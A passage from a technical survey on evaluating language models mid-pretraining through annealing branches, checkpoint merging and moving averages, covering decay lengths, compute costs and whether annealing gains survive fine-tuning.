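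The team branched again in the second pretraining phase, where the batches were four times as large. This decay ran from step 200,000 to step 250,000 of 500,000 and used about 0.42 trillion tokens. The team wanted a finished model for testing mid-training data. They continued that model in 16 short runs, each with a different data mixture and its own warmup, constant stretch and decay.

Together, the three extra decays used about 0.84 trillion tokens, 8% of the 10.5 trillion in pretraining. The 16 data trials used about 1.6 trillion, so measuring the model part-way through took about half as many tokens as choosing its data.

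### How long the branch should be

Published results disagree on how long the decay should be. In *IMU-1*'s ablation, a decay over 20% of the run matched cosine, while 10% and 30% did worse. Wen and colleagues found that the final loss hardly changed between decays of 8% and 12%. Before their main run, Liu and colleagues found that results kept improving as the decay got longer, and that its length mattered much more than whether the rate ended at zero or at a floor.

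Part of the conflict comes from what each team measured. Wen and colleagues compared lengths only within a narrow band, so their result doesn't rule out a gain at 20%. The *IMU-1* ablation used a model of 70 million weights and runs of only 9,000 iterations. To the three decimals given, all its reported losses are multiples of 1/64, which is the spacing between neighbouring numbers of this size in the low-precision format used for training. Each loss is therefore probably a single reading, not an average. If so, rounding alone could shift a difference between two losses by up to 0.016, and random variation between batches would add more. This would help explain why the 10% decay ended worse than no decay.

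The rest probably comes from run length. Weights need a certain number of steps to settle after the rate falls, and 10% of a short run may not provide enough. To show the size of this effect, the table uses the equation from Tissue and colleagues in the previous section, with the same constants, to give the final loss for a linear decay to zero in two runs of fixed length.

| Decay as share of the run | 15,000-step run | 60,000-step run |
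|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 2.850 | 2.699 |
| 5% | 2.841 | 2.683 |
| 10% | 2.830 | 2.672 |
| 20% | 2.820 | 2.669 |
| 30% | 2.820 | 2.670 |
| 40% | 2.825 | 2.673 |

In the shorter run, a 10% decay ends with a loss 0.009 nats higher than a 20% decay. In the longer run, the difference is only 0.003 nats. Both curves are flat around their minimum because a longer decay removes more noise but leaves fewer steps at the high rate. A very short decay ends with a noticeably higher loss in both runs.

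The equation assumes that a cut in the learning rate has nearly its full effect within a few thousand steps. Luo and colleagues found that the loss keeps falling slowly for much longer, so the best decays would be longer than those in the table. That could be why the LLM-jp team still saw improvements from longer decays in runs of 500,000 steps.

To measure a checkpoint, a sensible default branch length is 10% of the training steps so far, with a minimum of several thousand steps. To forecast the end of the run, the developer should use the planned length of the final decay, because a 100,000-step branch can't show what a 500,000-step decay would add.

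### Shape, floor and optimizer settings

The shape of the decay matters less. A square-root decay and a linear decay that starts from 70% of the constant rate are both safe choices for a branch, though Dremov and colleagues found the linear one slightly better in one comparison.

Wen and colleagues used a third shape, in which the reciprocal of the learning rate rises linearly until the rate reaches a tenth of its peak. Halfway through, the rate is down to 18% of the peak. Summed over the whole decay, the rate is 26% of what a constant rate would give, compared with 33% for the square root. Because the rate stops at a tenth of its peak, about a tenth of the noise remains. Every branch in a series should use the same shape, or differences in shape will look like progress.

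The same applies to AdamW's memory settings, which can matter as much as the shape of the decay. Dremov and colleagues point out that tuning these settings during a decay is practical because the decay is much shorter than the whole run. A mid-run branch is a good place to do this before the final decay.

### Which data to train the branch on

A branch on the ordinary training mix measures the annealing gap. But many developers introduce richer data during the final decay, and this branch will miss any gain from that data. A branch on the planned final mix comes closer to the finished model, but it combines the effects of annealing and the new data. Running both branches from the same checkpoint separates the two effects.

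Ostapenko, Guille-Escuret and colleagues (2025) used pairs like this in *Using Scaling Laws for Data Source Utility Estimation in Domain-Specific Pre-Training* to find out which data were worth buying or generating. They started from a model with 7 billion parameters that had trained on about 1.2 trillion tokens. Each test branch drew 10% of its text from the new source and 90% from the ordinary mix, while a control branch of the same length used only the ordinary mix. They measured the source's value as the difference in score between the two branches.

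The ranking of the sources changed with branch length across six lengths, from 2.1 billion to 75 billion tokens. For medical questions, web text that another model had rephrased did better in short branches, but ordinary web text filtered for quality overtook it in longer ones. The paper attributes this to the lack of variety in the rephrased text. Most points come from a single run, so individual comparisons are noisy. Still, testing only one short branch could easily have led to choosing the wrong source.

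According to Ostapenko and colleagues, Meta's Llama 3 team had already used this kind of test to judge data sets, annealing a half-trained 8-billion-parameter model over 40 billion tokens. The test works for choosing between data sets of a fixed size, but it doesn't show how the benefit grows with more data.

The format of the new data can also change a score without the model learning the subject. Ostapenko and colleagues added questions in the style of the MMLU benchmark to Wikipedia articles unrelated to medicine, then trained a branch on them. Its medical scores rose substantially when the model chose among listed options or wrote out an answer, but did not visibly change in a third format, which scores the probability of each answer as a continuation of the question. If a multiple-choice score jumps in a branch trained on the final mix, testing in more than one format helps show whether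 the model has learned more or has only become used to the test.

Context length is another setting that a branch can change by accident. In *MoganBert-TR*, Yılmaz, Taşdemir and Gözay (2026) trained a Turkish model that fills in missing words. They split its decay into two branches after a shared first part and ran the last part of one at a context of 1,024 tokens. That raised the average on a set of language tests by 0.49 ± 0.26 points over five pairs of runs and added about 4.3% to the cost. Sharing the first part of a decay avoids training it twice to compare two endings, and repeating the last part several times shows how much of a difference is due to chance.

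### What a series of branches costs

Suppose each branch is a fraction $f$ as long as the training before it, and that branches start when shares $s_1, s_2, \dots$ of the run are complete. The added compute, as a share of the run, is

$$f\,(s_1+s_2+\dots)$$

A developer who branches at every tenth of the run, from 1/10 to 9/10, increases the run's compute by a fraction $f \times 4.5$, which is 45% when $f = 0.1$. Later branches use more compute, and the one at 9/10 uses nearly as much as the first four combined.

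Branching each time the training compute doubles takes far less compute. Branches at 1/16, 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2 of the run add $0.1 \times 15/16$, or about 9%. Adding earlier branches barely changes this, because $1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + \dots$ never reaches 1, so the total stays below 10%. If each branch point comes at $r$ times the compute of the one before, the total stays below $f/(r-1)$.

| Branch points, as share of the run | Added compute, 10% branches | Added compute, 20% branches |
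|---|---|---|
| Every tenth, from 1/10 to 9/10 | 45% | 90% |
| 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 | 15% | 30% |
| 1/16, 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 | 9.4% | 19% |
| 1/16, 1/4 | 3.1% | 6.3% |

Doubling leaves the second half of the run without a branch. The LLM-jp team instead gave every branch the same number of steps, equal to 3.3% of the phase. This makes late branches practical, provided the fixed length gives the weights enough time to settle.

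A developer who only wants to rank several variants of a model may not need to anneal them all. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (*Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, 2026) compared eight ways of training a model with 150 million weights repeatedly on the same small body of text. They ranked the eight by the loss of their raw checkpoints, then annealed each one to check the ranking. Only two adjacent variants swapped places.

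But the change in loss was far from constant. Six of the eight variants improved by at most 0.017 nats or not at all, one got slightly worse, and the other improved by 0.086. That last variant replaced 15% of the input tokens at random and sometimes trained the model to predict several tokens ahead. Chen and colleagues think these two changes interfered with each other until the learning rate came down. Raw checkpoints were good enough to pick the best variant here, but a single correction applied to all eight would have been badly wrong for one. The models had also seen the same text many times and were overfitting, so annealing helped less than it would in an ordinary run.

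### Resuming from the annealed model

An ordinary branch ends with a model that the developer tests and then sets aside. WSD-S, a schedule from Wen and colleagues, avoids that waste by continuing training from the annealed checkpoint. The developer tests the model at the end of each decay, and training is one continuous run in which the learning rate dips several times.

Wen and colleagues tested models at 50, 100 and 200 billion tokens in one such run. The loss at each point was within 0.006 nats of that of a separate cosine run planned for that length. A run that repeated a full cosine schedule for each stretch did much worse, and was 0.04 nats behind at 100 billion tokens for the 0.6-billion-weight model. A sudden return to a high rate is therefore not harmful in itself, at least after a short time at low rates.

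WSD-S saves less over ordinary branches than it appears to. With checkpoints at 12,500, 25,000 and 50,000 steps and decays of 10%, ordinary branches need 3,750 extra steps, for a total of 53,750. WSD-S can put all 53,750 steps into the main run, but 3,750 of them still go into the first two decays, where the summed learning rate is only 26% of normal. By the two-term formula, those 3,750 steps are equivalent to about 960 at the peak rate, so WSD-S recovers about a quarter of the training that ordinary branches discard. This gives roughly 2% more progress along the slow direction, which is consistent with the slight advantage that Wen and colleagues measured at equal compute.

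Measuring a model with WSD-S also changes the model, because training continues from the decayed checkpoint. If a decay fails on an ordinary branch, the developer loses only that branch, but a failed decay in WSD-S becomes part of the run unless the developer has kept the state from before it. Wen and colleagues tested models of up to 1.2 billion weights with three decays each, so their results are weak evidence about a very large run with a dozen decays.

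WSD-S is still more convenient, because others can continue training from the finished model. A developer who releases an ordinary WSD model must also publish the last stable-phase checkpoint if others are to continue training it properly. Liu and colleagues seem to have done something similar to WSD-S once, at a larger scale. They chose the annealed branch as the final model of their first pretraining phase and describe the second phase as starting from the first phase's checkpoint. They report no comparison with a run that continued from the unannealed checkpoint.

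### How a branch goes wrong

A decay that is too short leaves noise in the model, so the branch understates what the run can do. The loss curve of that branch may still look normal, so the best test is to run a second branch that ends at the same step but is twice as long. If the longer branch has a much lower loss, the first was too short. In the 60,000-step run above, doubling the decay from 5% to 10% lowers the loss by 0.011 nats, and doubling it again lowers the loss by only another 0.003. In an evaluation of dangerous capabilities, underestimating the model is worse than overestimating it.

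A decay that starts just after a loss spike also ends with too high a loss. A developer can spot the problem before branching because the training loss is still above its pre-spike level. Wen and colleagues suggest waiting until the loss settles or going back to a checkpoint from before the spike. When one of their runs spiked after 22.5 billion tokens, they started the decay from the checkpoint at 22 billion. To have such a checkpoint, a developer needs to save the training state more often than the branching schedule requires.

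If the branch trains on different data from the final run, its forecast will be wrong even if the decay works perfectly. A branch trained on the ordinary mix will usually score below a final model that gets richer text, while a branch trained on richer text will overstate the annealing gap. In the second case the loss falls early, as in the Tamil model of Kumaresan and colleagues, where most of the drop came while the rate was still near its peak.

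A cosine run has no constant phase to branch from, so the copy's learning rate has already partly decayed, by an amount that depends on when the developer makes the copy. Suppose a developer branches from the midpoint of a 60,000-step cosine run and lowers the rate linearly to zero over 6,000 steps. The equation from Tissue and colleagues gives a loss of 2.726 at step 36,000. This is between the final losses of a cosine run planned for 36,000 steps (2.758) and a WSD run with the same 6,000-step decay (2.711).

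Later branches from the same cosine run start from lower learning rates and have less noise to remove, so the gap between raw and annealed checkpoints shrinks as the run goes on. When this happens, it is worth checking the schedule before concluding that annealing has stopped helping. A branch's scores are still a fair measure of what that model can do with most of its noise removed, but they can't be placed on one curve with scores from other points in the run.

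## Merging checkpoints instead of annealing

Averaging the weights of checkpoints that the run has already saved gives a model similar to an annealed one, without the thousands of extra training steps that an annealing branch takes. The simplest case is the interpolation experiment, where a model halfway between two raw checkpoints had a lower loss than either. A developer can choose how much each checkpoint counts so that the average imitates a particular decay schedule.

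### Why an average imitates a decay

Tian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *WSM*, show this with a few lines of algebra. Suppose a run at a constant learning rate saves checkpoints $\theta_0, \theta_1, \dots, \theta_k$, and let $u_i$ be the total change in the weights between checkpoints $i-1$ and $i$. Each checkpoint is then $\theta_0$ plus all the updates up to that point. If checkpoint $j$ gets a share $c_j$ of the average, and the shares add up to 1, the merged model is

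$$\hat\theta = \sum_{j=0}^{k} c_j\,\theta_j = \theta_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\,u_i, \qquad w_i = c_i + c_{i+1} + \dots + c_k$$

Every checkpoint saved after an update contains that update, so merging scales the update by those checkpoints' combined share of the average. Later updates appear in fewer checkpoints, so they count for less. A falling learning rate also shrinks later updates.

With four checkpoints and equal shares of 1/4, the three updates after $\theta_0$ count for 3/4, 1/2 and 1/4, which is a linear decay in three steps. To imitate some other schedule, a developer picks the $w_i$ and works backwards:

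$$c_k = w_k, \qquad c_j = w_j - w_{j+1}, \qquad c_0 = 1 - w_1$$

With the square-root decay, $1-\sqrt{x}$, the updates at $x$ = 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4 should count for 0.500, 0.293 and 0.134. The newest checkpoint therefore gets a share of 0.134, the next two get 0.293 − 0.134 = 0.159 and 0.500 − 0.293 = 0.207, and the oldest gets the remaining 0.500.

| Merge of four checkpoints | Shares, oldest to newest | How much the three updates count | Decay it imitates |
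|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 75%, 50%, 25% | Linear |
| Square-root shares | 50%, 21%, 16%, 13% | 50%, 29%, 13% | Square root |
| Exponential, each older checkpoint counting half as much | 7%, 13%, 27%, 53% | 93%, 80%, 53% | High until late, then a steep drop |

To imitate a square-root decay, a merge has to give the most weight to the oldest checkpoint, which is easy to get backwards. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes merging the last six checkpoints of a large model with a one-minus-square-root scheme that favours the most recent ones. If each checkpoint's weight follows $1-\sqrt{x}$ in its age, the five updates between checkpoints count for 97%, 90%, 78%, 62% and 39% of their full size, from oldest to newest. That is close to the $1-x^2$ decay, which Dremov and colleagues found leaves a lot of noise.

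### What the equivalence leaves out

The algebra is exact for the updates the run made. To treat the merged model as an annealed one, Tian and colleagues assume that the updates are independent of each other, and they ignore the optimizer's dependence on past gradients. In a real decay, smaller steps would produce different weights, and therefore different gradients.

This hardly matters along the slow direction, because the slope stays nearly the same. Averaging the checkpoints equally keeps about half of the progress made during the window, as a linear decay does. In the steep directions, a real decay keeps correcting the weights as the learning rate falls, while a merge can only average out the random displacements already in the checkpoints.

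In the one-weight model, averaging $N$ checkpoints that are far apart divides the excess loss by $N$. The 0.08-nat noise floor in the earlier example would fall to 0.02 nats with four checkpoints and 0.004 with twenty. Averaging the weights from every step can do as well as a decay. With $\eta h = 0.01$, averaging over 1,800 steps reduces the excess loss to about a tenth of its original value, as does the fastest decay over the same number of steps.

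Tian and colleagues merged checkpoints saved at different intervals over the same 80 billion tokens, and their results roughly fit this picture. Averaged over four of the five categories, the single checkpoint scored 59.0, and merges of 2, 4, 8 and 16 checkpoints scored 60.2, 61.0, 61.3 and 61.3. Merging four checkpoints gave most of the gain. The average excludes the language category, where the single checkpoint scored 15 points lower than any merge, which looks like an error.

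### Merging in place of a decay

Tian and colleagues propose dropping the decay phase and call their schedule warmup-stable-merge (WSM). They tested it on a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. The model had 16.3 billion weights, used 1.4 billion of them for each token, and had trained on 10.2 trillion tokens at a constant learning rate.

Two runs continued from that checkpoint on a smaller, higher-quality set of text. One lowered the learning rate over 400 billion tokens, and the other kept it constant and saved a checkpoint every 25 billion tokens for merging.

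| Final model | General knowledge | Language | Mathematics | Code | Professional knowledge | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square-root decay | 69.06 | 67.78 | 57.49 | 64.88 | 53.46 | 62.67 |
| Merge, exponential | 69.05 | 67.64 | 58.81 | 64.19 | 54.44 | 63.01 |
| Merge, equal shares | 70.22 | 68.67 | 58.81 | 65.58 | 56.04 | 63.95 |
| Merge, square-root | 70.27 | 68.26 | 59.65 | 65.70 | 55.42 | 64.06 |

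The merge with equal shares scored 1.3 points higher on average than the decay, but this probably overstates its advantage. For each method, Tian and colleagues report the checkpoint with the highest average score on the same benchmarks. They tried several window lengths for the merges, which gave merging more chances to score high by luck.

The decay also started at the moment the text changed. A falling learning rate limits how much a model can learn from new text, as in the mid-training experiment by Yano and colleagues. The constant-rate run could learn from the new text at full speed, and merging a short window of checkpoints then removed the noise. A decay that started later might have done better. Tian and colleagues found that merging had a smaller advantage when the text stayed the same.

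The period covered by the merged checkpoints affected scores more than their number or spacing. Longer periods gave better scores under equal and square-root weighting, with diminishing returns. Exponential weighting did worse and showed no clear trend with period length, which is unsurprising because much older checkpoints contribute almost nothing to an exponential average.

The merged model scored better than the decayed one but had a higher loss, 0.697 against 0.675. Tian and colleagues take this as a sign that the merged model generalizes better. Leftover noise would also raise the loss, though, and the better scores could come from having learned more from the new text. In either case, developers should not use a merged model's loss to forecast the annealed loss.

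Combining merging with decay gave no improvement in either order, which makes sense if both remove the same noise. The same company, Ant Group, trained its Ling 2.0 models without a decay phase. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025) reports that the final model used WSM with 32 checkpoints.

### Merged models as mid-run measurements

For testing a model during training, merging only has to match what a learning-rate decay would have produced. Tian and colleagues checked this at 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 trillion tokens of one run, each time comparing a real decay over 100 billion tokens with an equally weighted merge of four checkpoints from a window of the same length. The benchmark scores were consistently close, and merging avoided the 500 billion tokens of training that the five decays used.

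Li, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models*, report a similar test at ByteDance on a mixture-of-experts model with 13 billion weights, 1.3 billion of them active. They split its run at 1.4 trillion tokens and trained both copies for another 250 billion, one with a decaying learning rate and one with a constant rate. Merged checkpoints from the constant-rate copy performed much better than the decaying copy at first, when the decaying copy still had most of its noise, and about as well later.

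The gains over raw checkpoints were large on some tests. Merging raised this model's score on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, from 31.1 to 36.6. It raised the score of a model with 100 billion weights, 10 billion of them active, from 54.3 to 61.6.

NVIDIA used merged models to track the whole 25-trillion-token run of *Nemotron 3 Super*. It saved a checkpoint every 25 billion tokens and merged the checkpoints within windows of 125, 250 and 500 billion tokens, weighting them to imitate a square-root decay. During the stable phase, the best of the three merges averaged 2 to 4 points higher than the raw checkpoint across 12 benchmarks.

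That is more than the zero to two points Yano and colleagues found between annealed and constant-rate models. Taking the best of three windows at every point inflates the gain slightly. Half of the 12 benchmarks also require the model to write code or mathematical solutions, and the LLM-jp-4 scores rose most on long answers of this kind.

These merges may fall short of what a long decay can do. On a smaller model with 30 billion weights, the NVIDIA team found that merges beat decays when both covered about 500 billion tokens, but did no better at 1 and 1.5 trillion. During the main run's 5-trillion-token decay, the raw checkpoints had roughly caught up with the merges by the end. The team concludes that merging works best as a substitute for short decays, so a mid-run merge approximates a short annealing branch better than it predicts the finished model.

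For *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, NVIDIA nevertheless used a merged model for post-training. It chose from a large set of merges with windows of 125 billion to 1 trillion tokens, some with the order of the shares reversed or random, and picked a 500-billion-token merge that balanced knowledge, mathematics and code.

### Merging only to get a steadier score

Raw checkpoints from a stable phase also give noisy benchmark scores, which can hide a real trend or suggest a false one. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *MaP*, average recent checkpoints only for evaluation, while training continues from the latest raw checkpoint. They measure how steadily scores rise with Kendall's rank correlation:

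$$\tau = \frac{4P}{n(n-1)} - 1$$

Here $n$ is the number of checkpoints and $P$ is the number of pairs in which the later checkpoint scored higher. If every later checkpoint scored higher, $\tau$ would be 1, and with random scores it would be near 0. A $\tau$ of 0.25 means that the later checkpoint scored higher in 62% of pairs.

The table shows $\tau$ for single checkpoints and for equal-weight merges of 4, 8 and 12 checkpoints saved 12.5 billion tokens apart. The last row is the plain average of the column.

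| Task type | Benchmark | Single | 4 merged | 8 merged | 12 merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exams and reading | AGIEval | 0.579 | 0.845 | 0.813 | 0.722 |
| Exams and reading | RACE | 0.237 | 0.745 | 0.718 | 0.479 |
| Exams and reading | SQuAD 2.0 | 0.042 | 0.117 | 0.116 | 0.667 |
| Knowledge | MMLU | 0.248 | 0.200 | 0.282 | 0.389 |
| Knowledge | CMMLU | 0.705 | 0.817 | 0.846 | 0.944 |
| Knowledge | C-Eval | 0.533 | 0.650 | 0.718 | 0.667 |
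| Mathematics | GSM8K | 0.332 | 0.343 | 0.581 | 0.500 |
| Mathematics | MATH | 0.074 | 0.393 | 0.744 | 0.722 |
| Mathematics | GSM-Plus | 0.305 | 0.498 | 0.641 | 0.479 |
| Mathematics | CMATH | 0.220 | 0.700 | 0.684 | 0.254 |
| Code | HumanEval | 0.449 | 0.570 | 0.790 | 0.389 |
| Code | MBPP | 0.216 | 0.315 | 0.158 | 0.435 |
| Code | MBPP-Plus | 0.135 | 0.198 | 0.474 | 0.087 |
| Code | HumanEval-Plus | 0.426 | 0.509 | 0.614 | 0.423 |
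| | **Average** | **0.32** | **0.49** | **0.58** | **0.51** |

Merging four checkpoints made the trend clearer on most benchmarks, but it lowered $\tau$ on MMLU and barely changed it on GSM8K. Merging eight raised $\tau$ on both, though $\tau$ on MBPP was lower than with single checkpoints. With twelve, several of the gains shrank or disappeared. A longer window leaves fewer merged models to compare, which may explain part of the drop.

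The values also depend heavily on the run. In another experiment by Wang and colleagues, single checkpoints reached a $\tau$ of 0.893 on MMLU, so MMLU scores are not always as erratic as they are in the table, where $\tau$ is 0.248.

Some of the improvement also comes from the method itself, because two consecutive merges of four checkpoints share three of them and so tend to have similar scores. A steadier curve is still useful for spotting problems or comparing runs. When Wang and colleagues trained models on text rich in mathematics, code or general knowledge, the raw scores crossed repeatedly, while the merged scores showed each model ahead in its own subject. But $\tau$ does not measure how close a merged model's score is to an annealed model's.

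Merging also does not remove randomness in the test itself, such as when a model writes a correct program on one attempt and a wrong one on the next. For mathematics and code, Wang and colleagues therefore sampled 16 answers per problem and counted the problem as solved if any answer was right. Merging alone raised the average $\tau$ of their largest model across four benchmarks from 0.652 to 0.733, and adding this sampling method raised it to 0.808.

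### Moving averages kept during training

A developer can also update an average continuously during the run instead of merging saved checkpoints. The usual form is an exponential moving average, which after each step becomes

$$\bar\theta_t = \omega\,\bar\theta_{t-1} + (1-\omega)\,\theta_t$$

with $\omega$ slightly below 1. DeepSeek used one for its 2024 model, and the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the purpose as early estimation of performance after the learning-rate decay. The average sat in the memory of the ordinary processors and updated in the background, so it took no extra time or graphics-processor memory. DeepSeek still lowers the learning rate in its newer models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a cosine decay to a tenth of the peak near the end of training.

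A moving average has the drawback of lagging behind the model. Block and Zhang (2025) found in *EMA Without the Lag* that old weights in the average slow its progress during fine-tuning, and proposed a correction. The lag depends on the half-life, the time after which a set of weights counts half as much. In *Anytime Pretraining* (2026), the best moving average had a half-life of about 4% of the training so far. The average age of its weights is then about 6% of the training so far, so along the slow direction the moving average is roughly where the raw model was that much earlier.

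Because the half-life grows with the run, that method can be used without knowing the final length of training. A fixed setting can work badly. *Anytime Training with Schedule-Free Spectral Optimization* (2026) tested moving averages on a model with 125 million weights trained on 2.6 billion tokens. The best average, at a constant learning rate, reached a loss of 3.346, while the same optimizer with a cosine schedule reached 3.292. That difference of 0.054 nats is about as large as some of the annealing gaps measured by Yano and colleagues. The run was very short, so the result may not carry over to a large one, but it is a good reason to test a moving average against a real decay before relying on it.

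Saved checkpoints are more flexible than a moving average because a developer can try several averaging windows and decay shapes after training. A moving average computed during training has only one window and decay shape, so comparing several requires keeping several averages at once. *Anytime Pretraining* kept five, each as large as the model.

### Merging compared with an annealing branch

| | Merging saved checkpoints | Moving average | Annealing branch |
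|---|---|---|---|
| Extra training | None | None | Thousands of steps per branch |
| Storage | The weights of every checkpoint in the window | One extra copy of the weights per average | One copy of the full training state |
| Delay | Ready once the newest checkpoint is saved | Ready at any step | Ready when the decay ends |
| Choice of decay shape and length | Free, after the event | Fixed in advance | Free, but each choice needs another branch |
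| Effect of planned final data | Missing unless the run already trains on it | Missing unless the run already trains on it | Measurable |
| Closeness to a real decay | Good for short decays, doubtful for long ones | Depends on the half-life | A real decay, limited by its length |

Merging can save a lot of compute. NVIDIA's team estimates that tracking a run like *Nemotron 3 Super* with real decays would have taken about 4 trillion tokens, or 16% of pretraining. That assumes two decays of 1.5 trillion tokens and two of 0.5 trillion, which are long for a measurement. Branches like the 100,000-step ones in the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) would take less compute, but still much more than a merge.

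Merging does need more storage than annealing. At 32 bits per weight, a checkpoint of Nemotron 3 Super's 120.6 billion weights takes up about 480 gigabytes, so a window of 20 checkpoints takes nearly 10 terabytes. An annealing branch needs about 1.4 terabytes for the weights and AdamW's two averages. Ten terabytes is a small expense for a project of that size, and the developer can delete checkpoints once they leave the window.

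Merging also lets developers estimate the annealed model sooner. They can test a merge made at 10 trillion tokens that same day, whereas a branch started at that point has to finish its learning-rate decay first.

### When a merged model misleads

The most serious problem arises when the training data change inside the window. Suppose a run switched to code-rich text 125 billion tokens ago and merges checkpoints from its last 500 billion tokens with equal shares. By the formula above, each update since the switch counts for between almost 0% and 25% of its full weight, or about 12% on average. With shares that imitate a square-root decay, the average is only about 7%. The merged model therefore reflects very little of the new text. It could score lower on code than the raw checkpoint, and a developer testing it for new dangerous capabilities could miss one.

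Late data switches like this are common. The Nemotron 3 Super run switched to higher-quality text at 80% of training, just as its learning rate began to fall. Developers should merge only checkpoints saved since the switch and test the raw checkpoint as well. For the first few hundred billion tokens after the switch, a branch trained on the new data may give the only good measurement.

Wide windows are also a problem early in training, when the weights are still changing quickly. At 204 billion tokens, the ByteDance team found that merges of ten checkpoints saved 16 billion tokens apart scored below the raw model. The oldest checkpoint in that window had seen only 60 billion tokens. The best spacing grew with model size, from about 4 billion tokens for a 7-billion-weight model to about 80 billion for a 100-billion-weight model. *Extra-Merge* (2026) reports results only for the second half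 of training, where averaging starts to work. It also tries to make up for the lag by pushing the merged weights further in the direction recent merges have moved.

Merging loses most of its value once the learning rate has fallen. The ByteDance team explains that the checkpoints are then already close together in the same low-loss region, so their average is hardly better than any one of them. For the same reason, the benefit of merging should shrink steadily during a cosine run. But if a merge stops beating the raw checkpoint during a stable phase, the learning rate cannot be the cause, and the developer should check whether the window is too wide or the data have changed.

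## Whether the gain survives post-training

People rarely use a pretrained model before post-training, so a raw checkpoint understates a run only if the annealing gap survives that stage. In the most direct test, the raw model trailed the annealed one before supervised fine-tuning and led it by about a point afterwards.

### Fine-tuning with and without decay

Yano and colleagues fine-tuned all their pretrained models on Tülu 3, a public set of instructions and answers. They then averaged each model's scores on three benchmarks: AlpacaEval, where another model judges whether an answer to an instruction beats a reference answer; TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions; and MMLU.

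The constant-rate models are in effect raw checkpoints from the very end of a run. Before fine-tuning, they averaged 1.7 points below the best decayed model at 1 billion weights and 0.8 points below at 8 billion. After fine-tuning, they scored 0.3 points above the best decayed model at 1 billion (54.4 against 54.1) and 1.1 points above at 8 billion (55.0 against 53.9).

Comparing one model with the best of the six decayed models understates its lead, just as it overstated the deficit before fine-tuning. The table therefore shows the lead over their average, in points.

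| Benchmark | 1B, 350B tokens | 8B | 1B, 2T tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | +1.0 | +2.1 | +2.0 |
| TruthfulQA | +2.1 | +2.0 | +0.7 |
| MMLU | −0.2 | +0.1 | +0.6 |
| **Average** | **+1.0** | **+1.4** | **+1.1** |
| Average, against the best decayed model | +0.3 | +1.1 | +0.7 |

Almost all of the lead comes from the tests of following instructions and avoiding misconceptions. On MMLU, the closest of the three to a test of knowledge, the constant-rate models were level with the others in the first two columns and slightly ahead in the third. In these results, decay made little difference to measured knowledge.

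The results after mid-training are less clear-cut. The table compares the matched pairs, which differed only in whether the learning rate decayed during mid-training. The averages cover seven benchmarks, including GSM8K.

| Run | Average, constant rate | Average, decayed | GSM8K, constant rate | GSM8K, decayed | Lead of constant rate | Lead without GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 36.2 | 35.4 | 29.0 | 27.2 | +0.8 | +0.6 |
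| 8B | 44.7 | 42.2 | 54.7 | 34.5 | +2.5 | −0.5 |
| 1B, longer run | 34.2 | 32.3 | 30.3 | 20.4 | +1.9 | +0.6 |

At 8 billion weights, the whole lead comes from GSM8K. The decayed model scored 53.9 before fine-tuning and 34.5 after it, while the constant-rate model went from 52.8 to 54.7. Both models went from eight worked examples in the prompt to one, and both were fine-tuned at a very low rate of 0.000001, which should barely move the weights, so a 19-point fall is strange. It could be a real weakness of the decayed model or a fault in one evaluation. The decayed model's ten-point deficit on GSM8K in the longer run also makes its suspiciously low score before fine-tuning a little more believable.

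### How the differences compare with chance

Yano and colleagues report one run per schedule and no error bars. AlpacaEval and TruthfulQA have about 800 questions each, so a single score has a standard error of roughly 1.5 points, and the average of the three benchmarks has one of about 0.8. A lead of 0.3 points could easily be noise, and a lead of 1.1 is only weak evidence of a real difference.

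But all the models answered the same questions, which cancels some of the error. The averages of the six decayed models have a standard deviation of only about 0.3 points at each size, and the constant-rate models score three to five standard deviations above them. The constant-rate model came first in all six of the team's comparisons, each against six or seven decayed models. If the schedule made no difference and the comparisons were independent, that would happen about once in 176,000 tries. Luck is therefore a poor explanation for the direction of the effect, though the size of the effect is uncertain.

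The procedure could still favour one schedule. The team tried a range of fine-tuning learning rates for each model and kept the one with the best AlpacaEval score, which then made up a third of the average. The reference answers came from a lightly fine-tuned version of the constant-rate model. Every model had the same sweep and reference, and it isn't obvious which schedule this would help, but a second judge and a second reference would have been a useful check.

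Noisy scoring can also make model rankings appear to change after fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues pretrained 12 small models with different strategies, including different learning-rate schedules, and gave them all the same fine-tuning. When they scored one answer per problem, 50% of the 66 pairs of models changed order, so the ranking before fine-tuning predicted the ranking after it no better than chance. With their 16-answer scoring, only 23% changed order, so more than half of the apparent reversals came from noisy scoring.

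The benchmark scores that Yano and colleagues measured before fine-tuning were noisy too, which weakens the claim that models with better scores became worse after fine-tuning. The gaps in pretraining loss were far too large to be noise, so a safer reading is that lowering the loss by 0.07 to 0.13 nats led to no improvement after fine-tuning.

### The flatness explanation

In the one-weight model, a raw checkpoint should never outperform an annealed one after fine-tuning, because it starts higher on the same parabola and fine-tuning pushes both in the same direction. If the raw checkpoint does better, something other than noise must differ between them, and Yano and colleagues think it is curvature.

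They measured sharpness as the sum of the curvatures in all directions:

$$\text{Sharpness}(\theta) = \mathrm{Tr}(H) = \sum_i \frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial\theta_i^2}$$

Curvature rose as the learning rate fell and ended two to three times higher in the decayed models. In the one-weight model, each step multiplies the weight's distance from its best value by $1-\eta h$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $h$ is the curvature, so the distance grows without limit if $\eta h$ exceeds 2. This suggests that a high rate keeps the weights out of regions with curvature above $2/\eta$, and that lowering the rate lets them in.

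Watts and colleagues show how curvature turns into forgetting. If fine-tuning moves the weights by $\Delta$, and the model starts near a minimum of the pretraining loss, that loss rises by about

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^{\top}H\,\Delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert\Delta\rVert^2\,\kappa$$

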